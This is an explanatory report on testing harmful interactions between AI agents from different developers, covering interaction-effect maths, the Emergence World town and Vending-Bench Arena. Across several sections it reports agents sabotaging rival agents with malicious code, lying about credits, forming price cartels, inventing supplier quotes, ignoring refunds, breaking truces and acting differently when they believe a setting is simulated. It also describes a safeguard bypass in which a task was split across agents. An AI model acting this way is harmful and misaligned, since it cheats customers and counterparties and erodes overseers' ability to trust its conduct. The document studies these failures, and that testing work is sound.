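# Pre-deployment testing for harmful interactions between AI models from different developers

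## What interaction testing is and why it cannot cover every combination

Interaction testing means running AI agents from different companies together, before release, to find harms that tests of each agent on its own would miss. An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that shops for its user by browsing the web, comparing prices, selecting an item and completing the checkout. If the shop also uses an agent to answer questions and grant refunds, the two agents handle the sale between them, and they may come from rival companies that have never run them together.

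The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions, turns the model's output into actions such as a payment or a file edit, and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. For testing purposes, a familiar model in a new harness is therefore a new agent. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work, often using another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all of them ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The counterparty is the other agent in an encounter, and is usually run by someone else.

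### What developers test before release

Developers mostly test one model at a time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, covers the model's capabilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automated AI research, as well as the risk of serious misaligned behaviour. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also tested multi-agent orchestration, in which several agents divide up a task. Such testing is still unusual. Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that, apart from some basic capability tests for Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card was a simulated vending-machine market.

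Developers seldom publish safety tests of even a single finished agent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for four of the 30 products they examined, and no internal safety results for 25. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports that most academic studies of how groups of agents behave run every agent on the same base model, and that studies that mix models have tended to score them on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding.

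A developer can find some interaction failures by testing only its own models. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes groups of Claude agents placed in markets, shared codebases and group decisions. Several of the groups failed in ways that a test of one agent could not have shown. The article acknowledges that deployed agents presumably won't all be Claudes, and there is some evidence that the mix of models affects behavior. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents running the same model behaved differently in a mixed population than in a population of that model alone.

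### Measuring an interaction effect

Suppose a tester fixes a scenario, say a customer's agent asking a shop's agent for a refund, and fixes what counts as harm, say a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The harm rate h(X, Y) is the share of runs that end in that harm when agents X and Y meet. The tester needs three such rates: A among copies of itself, B among copies of itself, and A with B. The interaction effect is the part of the mixed rate that the agents' separate behaviour does not predict:

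interaction effect = h(A, B) − [h(A, A) + h(B, B)] / 2

Suppose model A causes harm in 2% of runs with its own copies, model B causes harm in 3% of runs with its own copies, and the mixed pair causes harm in 10% of runs. The own-copy rates average 2.5%, so the interaction effect is 7.5 percentage points. Three quarters of the harm in the mixed runs is beyond what you would expect from the own-copy tests.

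Taking the average assumes that each agent adds a fixed amount to the risk, whichever agent it is paired with. Each copy of A then adds 1 percentage point and each copy of B adds 1.5, so one of each gives 2.5%. This is the additive baseline. But risks may multiply instead. For example, a careless shop agent might double the risk from any customer's agent it deals with. In that case the baseline is the geometric mean, the square root of h(A, A) × h(B, B), which is 2.45% here. The choice of baseline hardly matters with these numbers, since 10% is about four times either one.

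The choice of baseline matters a great deal when the own-copy rates are far apart. If A's rate is still 2% and the mixed pair's is still 10%, but B causes harm in 18% of runs with its own copies, the additive baseline is (2 + 18) / 2 = 10%, which implies no interaction. The multiplicative baseline is √(2 × 18) = 6%, so the mixed pair causes harm two thirds more often than expected. If the mixed rate were 8%, even the direction of the interaction would depend on the baseline, since the rate would be 2 percentage points below the additive prediction but a third above the multiplicative one.

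A tester should therefore name the baseline before the runs begin, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the one that gives the preferred answer. The additive baseline seems the better default for release decisions, because multiplying the difference in rates by the number of encounters gives the number of extra harms, which a regulator or insurer would want to know. When the agents have different roles, such as buyer and seller, the mixed rate should be the average of runs with A buying from B and runs with B buying from A. Otherwise, one agent's weakness at selling could be mistaken for an interaction.

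Some mixtures of models show little or no effect. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports one such mixture in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players must infer what they hold from one another's hints. Teams made only of Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9 points, and teams made only of o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored in between, as simple averaging predicts. This evidence is preliminary and covers only two models' scores in one game, but it is a reason not to assume that every mixture is dangerous.

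An interaction effect of zero does not mean that a pair is safe, either. In one of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same good at the same wholesale cost, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When every direct channel was closed, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. If a rival developer's agents and a mixed group both did the same, the interaction effect would be zero, but customers would overpay in all three markets. Testers therefore need to publish the three raw rates along with the difference between them.

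### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most widely used classification of multi-agent failures. It sorts them by whether the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes (5%) before this training and in 31 of 40 (77.5%) after it. Neither convention is wrong, and a developer who tested either model with copies of itself would probably have found no problem. The researchers designed the experiment to produce a clash, so it shows that such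 failures are possible but not how common they are.

Conflict arises when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. The report gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if thousands of people use one, restaurants turn diners away from tables that will stand empty.

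Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software that was far simpler than a language model. Margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across markets with any competition, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted towards collusive prices.

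Testers need to measure these failures differently. Miscoordination usually causes a task to fail. In collusion, every agent succeeds at the task its deployer set, but customers outside the exchange bear the loss, so a test that scores only task success would record a good result.

Harmful interactions do not require an attacker. In one Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled rival accounts, ran scripts that killed competing processes and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Incompatible instructions caused the conflict, so such cases belong with accidental interactions, even though this one looked like an attack.

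Deliberate attack is a separate problem. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva distinguish accidental harm from cases in which someone tricks agents into leaking information or uses the links between them to spread a virus. Anderson describes one such case from 2025, in which a hacking group got an espionage campaign past Anthropic's safeguards by splitting it into harmless-looking parts and giving them to separate Claude agents. The two problems require different tests because an attacker searches for the worst combination and then uses it repeatedly, so the average harm rate across ordinary encounters is a poor measure of the danger. Those ordinary encounters are what matter for accidental harm, which is the subject here.

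### Counting the combinations

If 21 agent products are on the market at once, fewer than Staufer and colleagues indexed, they form 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 pairs and 21 × 20 × 19 / 6 = 1,330 triples. Old versions also stay in use after products are updated. With three versions of each product in use, every pair of products has 3 × 3 = 9 version combinations and every triple has 27, which makes 1,890 pairs and 35,910 triples. These totals exclude encounters between two versions of the same product.

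One run per pair is not enough, because an agent's output varies from run to run. Ten scenarios with 30 repeats each mean 300 runs per pair, or 567,000 runs for all the pairs. Even with 30 repeats, a clean result in one scenario is weak evidence that a pair is safe. The chance of seeing no harmful runs is about 4% for a pair with a true harm rate of 10%, and about 47% for a pair at the 2.5% baseline. Pooling the ten scenarios makes the two rates easier to tell apart, since 300 runs should yield about 30 harmful ones at the higher rate and seven or eight at the lower, but it also hides any pair that fails badly in only one scenario.

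Over half a million runs is a lot, though perhaps not impossible for a big developer if the runs are short. Testing a new version of one product would take fewer, 18,000 runs against 60 counterparties (three versions of each of the 20 other products). Full coverage is out of reach because deployers choose their own instructions, tools and harnesses. If each version is used with just five sets of instructions, four sets of tools and two harnesses, it has 40 configurations, and the number of pairs grows by a factor of 1,600 (40 × 40).

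| What varies | Pairs | Triples | Runs to test every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 products, one version each | 210 | 1,330 | 63,000 |
| 21 products, three versions each | 1,890 | 35,910 | 567,000 |
| The same, with 40 configurations per version | 3,024,000 | about 2.3 billion | about 907 million |

Real deployers write far more than five sets of instructions, and the table covers only groups of up to three. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* calls comprehensive testing infeasible beyond small numbers of agents for this reason.

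There would be fewer combinations to test if products on the same model behaved alike, since nearly all the products in the index are built on three model families. Staufer and colleagues grant that this concentration could simplify evaluation, but they argue that the behaviour that matters for safety depends more on planning, tools, memory and policies than on the model's raw capabilities. Nine of their 30 products also explicitly let the customer choose among models from different providers. Two shops could run the same product on different models, or the same model with different permissions. Testers would have to measure how far results carry over from one configuration to another.

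No single company has access to all the parts, either. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's position. Its Breeze product lets businesses assemble their own agents on OpenAI's models, but HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. None of these companies has access to the counterparty's agent, which has its own model, harness and instructions. Existing guidance often begins with the easier case of a single organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that one organisation controls every agent, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), gives agents under a single organisation's governance their own chapter. The SIPRI essay found no framework that required, or even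 enabled, laboratories to test their agents against one another's.

Anyone who wants to test interactions before release therefore has to decide which combinations are worth testing, and who can test them when no company has all the models. Drug developers, software engineers and trading venues have each had to answer at least one of these questions.

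## Emergence World: four developers' models in one simulated town

Emergence World is a simulated town in which every resident is an AI agent. Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup, built the town and in spring 2026 ran five copies of it for 15 days, each with ten residents. Four copies each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, Gemini 3 Flash from Google or GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth mixed all four. The single-model towns show how each model behaves among copies of itself, so the study has most of what it would need to measure an interaction effect, but it does not measure one.

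### How the town works

On each turn, the harness sends the model a description of its resident's situation, including the time, the weather, who is nearby and what the resident remembers. The model acts by choosing from more than 120 tools, which let it do things like walk somewhere, write a blog post or propose a law. The harness discards anything the model writes outside a tool call. Some tools work only in one place. For example, a resident has to be at the town hall to vote. Proposals pass with 70% support, and residents can vote to remove a resident from the town.

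Residents' energy drains constantly, and they die when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each resident starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting recent achievements to the others, who vote on who should get the next grant. A resident who runs short can ask for a gift or steal.

Akkil and colleagues gave all five worlds the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources. They counted a crime each time a resident succeeded in punching another resident, stealing credits or setting fire to a building. A theft takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, and a fire closes a building for four hours.

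The researchers told every agent that these acts were illegal, but their instructions also made crime attractive. Agents need "influence" as well as energy, and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain it. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The researchers included such tools to create moral dilemmas. The crime counts therefore measure how the models respond to deliberate temptations, and are a poor guide to how often agents would do harm in a shop or an office.

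### Crimes and survivors

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and published figures from one representative run of each:

| World | Crimes | Survivors (of 10) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Residents cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | Everyone died within about four days |
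| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Everyone died within seven days |
| All four models | 352 | 3 | Crime rose steeply, then levelled off as residents died |

The crime totals are hard to compare because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's total is almost four times Grok's, but both worlds had about 46 crimes a day while they lasted. GPT-5-mini's low total isn't evidence of good conduct, because its agents neglected the actions that would have kept them alive and couldn't commit crimes once they were dead.

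*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) ranked Claude first, which matches its record of no crimes, but Claude did worst on honesty. Akkil and colleagues used another model to flag possible lies and then checked the flags against the town's records. In the Claude world, they confirmed 18 cases in which a resident claimed to have no credits left, usually while begging for one, when the ledger showed that it had some. The mixed world had 12 confirmed deceptions of all kinds, the Gemini world five and the Grok world four. One lie sent to five neighbours counts as five, so the Claude figure comes from a handful of episodes. Even so, a test that counted only crimes would have missed them.

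### Who committed the crimes in the mixed world

The mixed world had the same ten characters as the other worlds, and a fixed model controlled each character. The rates below are crimes per 100 actions.

| Model | Residents | Crimes in mixed world | Rate in mixed world | Rate in own world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kade (risk researcher), Lovely (community anchor) | 3 | 0.04 | 0 |
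| GPT-5-mini | Horizon (explorer), Spark (innovation leader) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Genome (scientist), Anvil (capability architect), Blackbox (intelligence specialist) | 10 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Anchor (conflict mediator), Flora (resource strategist), Mira (behaviour analyst) | 219 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of these crimes. The four models' crimes total 237, but the company reported 352 for the same world, and Akkil and colleagues do not explain the gap. They also give the number of Flora's fires as 28 in the breakdown by agent but 56 in their account of the run.

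Whether mixing the models appears to have increased or reduced crime depends on which of the two published totals is used. In the single-model worlds, residents committed an average of 68.3 crimes each with Gemini, 18.3 with Grok, 0.2 with GPT-5-mini and none with Claude. If each of the mixed world's ten residents had matched the average for its model, they would have committed about 260 crimes in total. The company's total of 352 is 35% above that baseline, and the other total, 237, is 9% below it. The baseline is rough because it ignores how long each resident lived.

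Rates per action partly address that problem, and they show the largest change among the Grok agents. Grok agents took 2,277 actions in the mixed world and committed ten crimes. At their rate in the Grok world, they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. Alternatively, Grok agents may mostly fight one another. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day, Anchor hit back at once, and chains of revenge continued until the population died out. In the mixed world, Gemini ran Anchor, so only one of that pair was a Grok agent. Under either explanation, the Grok agents' behaviour seems to have depended on which agents they lived with, and the mixed world made them less harmful.

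### Why a Claude agent turned to theft

A much smaller result drew the most attention. Claude agents were counted as committing no crimes in their own world and three in the mixed one. Kade committed all three against Flora, which had been burning buildings for days. On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The study's own definition of crime does not include threats, so only the two thefts qualify. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no crimes.

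Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift". They infer that an agent's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its designers intended) depends partly on the norms of the population around it. They go further in the company's summary, where they write of Claude-based agents in the plural and suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

Retaliation explains the episode better than learning does. Kade attacked only the neighbour who had burned its home, and it never adopted Flora's habit of arson. Crime was also not the norm in the mixed world, where eight of the ten residents committed 21 of the 237 crimes between them, so a Claude agent that copied its typical neighbour would have had little crime to copy. Akkil and colleagues describe the town inconsistently, crediting a "low-violation majority" with calming the Grok agents but saying that the Claude agents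 lived among a "high-violation majority".

If Kade was retaliating, the episode is still an interaction failure, because nobody in the Claude world provoked Kade in this way. But retaliation and the spread of norms between models call for different tests. A developer could test for retaliation by adding a simple scripted arsonist to a town of only its own models. Norms that spread from one model to another would be much harder to find without real mixed populations.

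Scarcity may also have contributed to the thefts. Kade needed credits to stay alive and could get them quickly by stealing, and seven of the ten residents died before the simulation ended. Kade's threat mentioned the fires but not money, which suggests revenge, although both motives are possible. The simulation logged every transfer, so Kade's balance just before the thefts could help show whether scarcity was a factor.

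Chance could explain the contrast between zero and three more easily than it first appears. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in the mixed world. Kade took 1,826 in the Claude world, so its ten residents took roughly 18,000 if the other nine were about as active. The mixed world would then account for 31% of all Claude actions. If every Claude action had the same tiny probability of an outbreak in either world, a single outbreak would have a 31% chance of happening in the mixed world. The chance of all three acts happening there would be only 3% if they were independent, but they were part of one quarrel, so 31% is the fairer figure. It would be 18% if the Claude world's residents averaged twice as many actions as Kade.

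Unlike crime, confirmed deception by Claude agents was lower in the mixed world. None of the 12 confirmed deceptions there came from a Claude agent, while the Claude world had 18. But two agents and a handful of episodes are too little evidence to conclude that living with other developers' models made Claude more honest, and one quarrel is too little to conclude that it made Claude more criminal.

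The study also tried only one mixture. Kade was always the risk researcher, told to take risks that other agents avoid, and Lovely was always the community anchor, told to ask whether the town should do something as well as whether it could. The role alone cannot explain Kade's thefts, since Kade had the same role in the Claude world and stole nothing, but it might still explain why Kade reacted to the fires and Lovely did not. Akkil and colleagues report that each world's broad behaviour was consistent across repeated runs, while the numbers varied. This is reassuring about large differences, such as the collapse of the Grok world, but much less reassuring about two thefts, because the published figures do not show whether a Claude agent stole in the other mixed runs. The researchers present these observations as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models.

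### Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system

Akkil and colleagues argue more broadly that safety is a property of the deployed system, not just the model. They use "system" to mean the population of agents, the environment they act in and the feedback between them. They argue that a model certified as safe in isolation may behave unsafely among other companies' models, so certifiers should test it in representative mixtures.

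Kade's thefts are weak evidence for this, but the town's design gives a better reason to believe it. The harness blocks residents from voting anywhere but the town hall, however well the model argues. If it had blocked them from starting fires too, Flora would have burned nothing while running on the same model. The tools, permissions and checks around a model therefore affect how much harm it can do, whether or not agents influence one another's conduct.

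The model still matters a great deal. Under identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from none to 683 across the worlds. Kade's character broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when Grok ran it in the Grok world, and in 0.07% when Claude ran it in the mixed world. A tester who saw only the four single-model worlds would have been right to worry about Gemini and almost right to clear Claude, but would have badly overestimated the danger from Grok in the mixed town. On this evidence, mixed tests are worth adding to single-model tests, which already predict a good deal. Emergence AI has a stake in the argument, since it runs a platform for the kind of test it recommends.

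### A design that would isolate the effect

To measure the influence of the population, a tester needs to change the neighbours and keep everything else the same. For example, Kade could run on Claude throughout, starting with nine Claude neighbours. The tester would then replace the neighbours one at a time with Gemini agents in the same roles until all nine run on Gemini, giving ten mixtures in total. If the neighbours have no effect, Kade should commit crimes equally often in all ten. The order of replacement should be random, because swapping Flora first could have a different effect from swapping Lovely first. The tester should also repeat the series with other residents in Kade's place, because the model may behave differently in other roles.

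More Gemini neighbours also mean more fires, so a rising crime rate would not distinguish retaliation from learned norms. Two further tests could help distinguish them. In the first, a scripted resident burns Kade's home on a fixed schedule in an otherwise all-Claude town. If Kade steals from the scripted resident as readily as it stole from Flora, provocation is enough to explain the thefts. In the second, the tester moves Kade, with its memories intact, from a mixed town to a fresh Claude one. Kade should keep stealing there if it had learned to steal, and stop if it was only retaliating. Giving every resident more credits in some runs would test whether scarcity contributes to the thefts.

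These comparisons require repeated runs of each mixture. If a tester runs the all-Claude town five times and Kade commits no crimes, the true share of runs in which Kade commits a crime could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Suppose Kade commits a crime in 10% of runs with one mixture and 50% with another. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 20 runs of each, or 200 runs for the full series of ten mixtures. A smaller first pass could use zero, one, five and nine replacements, which would take 80 runs. The tester should publish the result of every run, because an average or a representative run hides the variance that readers need to judge whether a difference is real.

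Shorter runs would also save money, and Akkil and colleagues found that the five worlds had clearly diverged within the first week. But a one-week test would have missed Kade's thefts on day 10, the behaviour that made the study well known. Live news and weather are easier to give up, and the researchers note that testers can switch these feeds off to give every run the same conditions.

After the first study, *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Emergence AI had run eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats, and that agents readily teamed up to get around safety restrictions.

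For the original study, Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models instead of the four developers' strongest because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing. They caution that flagship models may behave differently. The models they used were already public, so Emergence AI could mix them without the developers' help. Before release, only the developer has the new model, but it could run the replacement design itself, with that model as Kade and rivals' public models as the neighbours. Two unreleased models from rival companies could be tested together only if one company shared its model with the other or both shared theirs with a third party.

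## Vending-Bench Arena and other simulated markets

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulated market in which AI agents built on different developers' models run competing vending machines. It comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents and also lets them run real shops and vending machines. The agents all have the same commercial goal, unlike the residents of Emergence World, who were left to find their own purposes. Andon Labs repeated the test through 2026 as new models came out, so conduct can be compared from one model to the next, although the rivals changed too.

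### How the test works

The Arena grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which tested whether a single agent could run one vending machine as a simple business over a long period. Every model had some runs that went wrong because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot its orders or fell into loops from which it rarely recovered.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated.

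In the Arena, all the machines are at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately, so cooperation helps an agent only if it raises that agent's balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, the agents in the July round knew their rivals were AI but saw only human names, so they could not tell which model they were dealing with.

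A single-player year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) on average. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. If agents use as many tokens in the Arena as they do alone, a game between GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 costs about $580. At that price, playing 30 games for each of the 210 possible pairs of 21 products would cost about $3.7 million. Testing one new product against the other 20 would take 600 games and cost about $350,000, which a large developer could afford.

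### The rounds of 2026

| Results dated | Models | Main finding | Newest Claude model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement among all four | February |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 won; Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds | 16 April |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 lost to both rivals | 28 May |
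| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices | 9 June |
| 24 July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games | 24 July |
| 24 September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Nobody colluded; GPT-6 Sol won three of four games | 22 September |

Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. One rival was an older Claude model, but the other two came from Google and OpenAI, so the agents did not need to share a developer to form a cartel.

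The public learned of the April result from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had an obvious interest in it. Altman said that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Andon Labs later supported part of this, reporting that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers had been real.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and that the company found no deception. But the model still sometimes colluded actively. In one case it agreed to a price-fixing proposal, raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34% and later wrote that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also often threatened price wars against agents that undercut the agreed price.

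Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only agent that started any price-fixing in the five June games. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make one competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, but it still finished last.

### Broken truces and a misreported score

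In the July round, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) takes these totals from Andon Labs' post and describes the truces as part of schemes to coordinate prices. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between sellers.

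The totals of broken price agreements are a poor measure of harm. Breaking an agreement deceives rivals but lowers prices for customers, so an agent that kept every agreement would score zero even though its customers paid more. The totals also depend on how many agreements each agent made. A better measure of harm to customers is how far prices rose above what they would have been without any agreement, and for how long.

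Refunds show more clearly how the agents treated customers. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty.

TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Some press reports instead say that Opus 5 made $11,182 in this contest, but that is its average from the single-player test, which Andon Labs lists as $11,181.87. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the figure as the highest balance among the three competitors, and TechRepublic also ties it to competitive play. The mistake makes collusion and broken promises look like the way to a record score, although the agent that broke the most truces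 lost.

### Why Anthropic's audit gave a different picture

According to TechFeed's summary, Anthropic's release documents for Opus 5 reported that it had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models and a better overall score for misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. A few days later, readers learned that the model had invented competing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers.

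Both findings can be true because they are averages over different situations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's audit as covering thousands of simulated scenarios. If 1% of those scenarios involved haggling for profit, and a model lied in all of them and in no others, its deception rate would be 1% in the audit but 100% in a test made up entirely of haggling.

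The length of a test also affects how often it finds lies. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of lying in any message, a ten-message conversation has about a 1% chance of containing a lie. Over 3,000 messages, which is at the low end for a simulated year of vending, the chance rises to 95%. The two tests may also count different things, since an auditor looking for false statements could reasonably pass over an ignored refund request.

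These explanations reconcile the findings, but the audit is still not a good guide to behaviour in the simulated market. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 in May and a lot by Opus 5 in July, whereas Anthropic's audit ranked Opus 5 as the more honest. A new model can therefore improve on average but get worse in one setting, and a deployer planning to use it for purchasing would care mostly about how it behaves in markets. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it said it had broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledged that the tests still had limits.

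### Whether the games came before release

Andon Labs published its results for Opus 4.8 the day Anthropic released the model, according to the release dates in *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026). Its Fable 5 post also appeared on launch day, and its July round is dated 24 July, the same day as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026). Each agent needs thousands of messages to finish a year, and Andon Labs had also rerun Opus 4.8's single-player test at a second reasoning setting, so it almost certainly had access to all three models before the public did.

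The other rounds are harder to date relative to the models' releases. The April results came a week after the release of Opus 4.7, and the September results came two days after the release of Opus 5.5, so the games in either round could have been played before or after release. Reports of the Opus 4.6 round, such as Futurism's, followed the model's announcement but do not establish when the games took place.

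A third party with early access to a new model can thus run mixed games before release, just as the model's developer can. But results published on launch day can affect the launch only if the developer saw them earlier and was willing to delay it.

### Objections to the test

Every agent's instructions say that only its final bank balance counts, which encourages misconduct. A deployer that also forbade price coordination might see much less of it. In a separate test mentioned by TechRepublic, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. The Arena should therefore include games that forbid price coordination, because a model that colludes only when nobody has forbidden it is a smaller and more fixable risk than one that colludes regardless.

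All the models had a profit motive, though, so it cannot explain the differences between them. In these games, at least, an agent could do well without mistreating customers or rivals. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel and still finished ahead of Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying more than 75 times as much in refunds as Opus 5.

A more serious worry is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 noted that "in this sim" agents could message one another about prices, and went ahead. An agent that believed its customers were real might behave better. But the same awareness sometimes restrained the models. Opus 4.8 declined one deal because it was "probably against the rules" and might bring a penalty. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but proposed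 it later in the same game. According to TechFeed, Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, argues that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real work. That seems right, and it means that neither good nor bad behavior in the simulation automatically carries over to real customers.

Andon Labs has since launched *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which agents think up companies and try to profit from actual sales. This removes most of the doubt about realism, but it would be a bad way to test an unreleased model for collusion, because real people would pay any inflated prices.

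The number of games is small, but some differences are too large to attribute to chance. Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a split that extreme would occur about 0.5% of the time. The evidence for a difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is weaker. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

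Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, while Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, so we can't tell from the statistics alone whether the model changed or just met less willing partners. Andon Labs read the logs and found that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, so less willing partners are unlikely to be the full explanation. Rerunning Opus 5.5 against July's opponents would show how much the change in opponents mattered.

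Scores depend on the rivals as well:

| Model | Alone | In the September Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Opus 5.5 lost much less money to competition than the other models did, which moved it from $1,302 behind Grok 4.7 to $164 ahead. The order of those two could easily change again, since there were only four games.

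### Harm that follows a model and harm that needs a partner

Some of the misconduct had nothing to do with rival agents. While playing alone, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it was really paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Grok 4.7, also playing alone, misquoted a wholesaler's price to another supplier. A developer can find this kind of lying with the single-player test, which costs less than an Arena game because only one agent runs.

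A cartel needs one agent to propose it and another to accept. In the June games, Fable 5 proposed, Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 refused. If the same pattern held with two agents at a time, Opus 4.8 would form cartels with Fable 5 but not with GPT-5.5, or with a copy of itself, because neither copy would propose one. Five games are too few to be sure of this, and Opus 4.8's cartels in the other simulations are a reason to doubt it. But the games show how a model could pass every test among its own copies and still collude in a mixed market.

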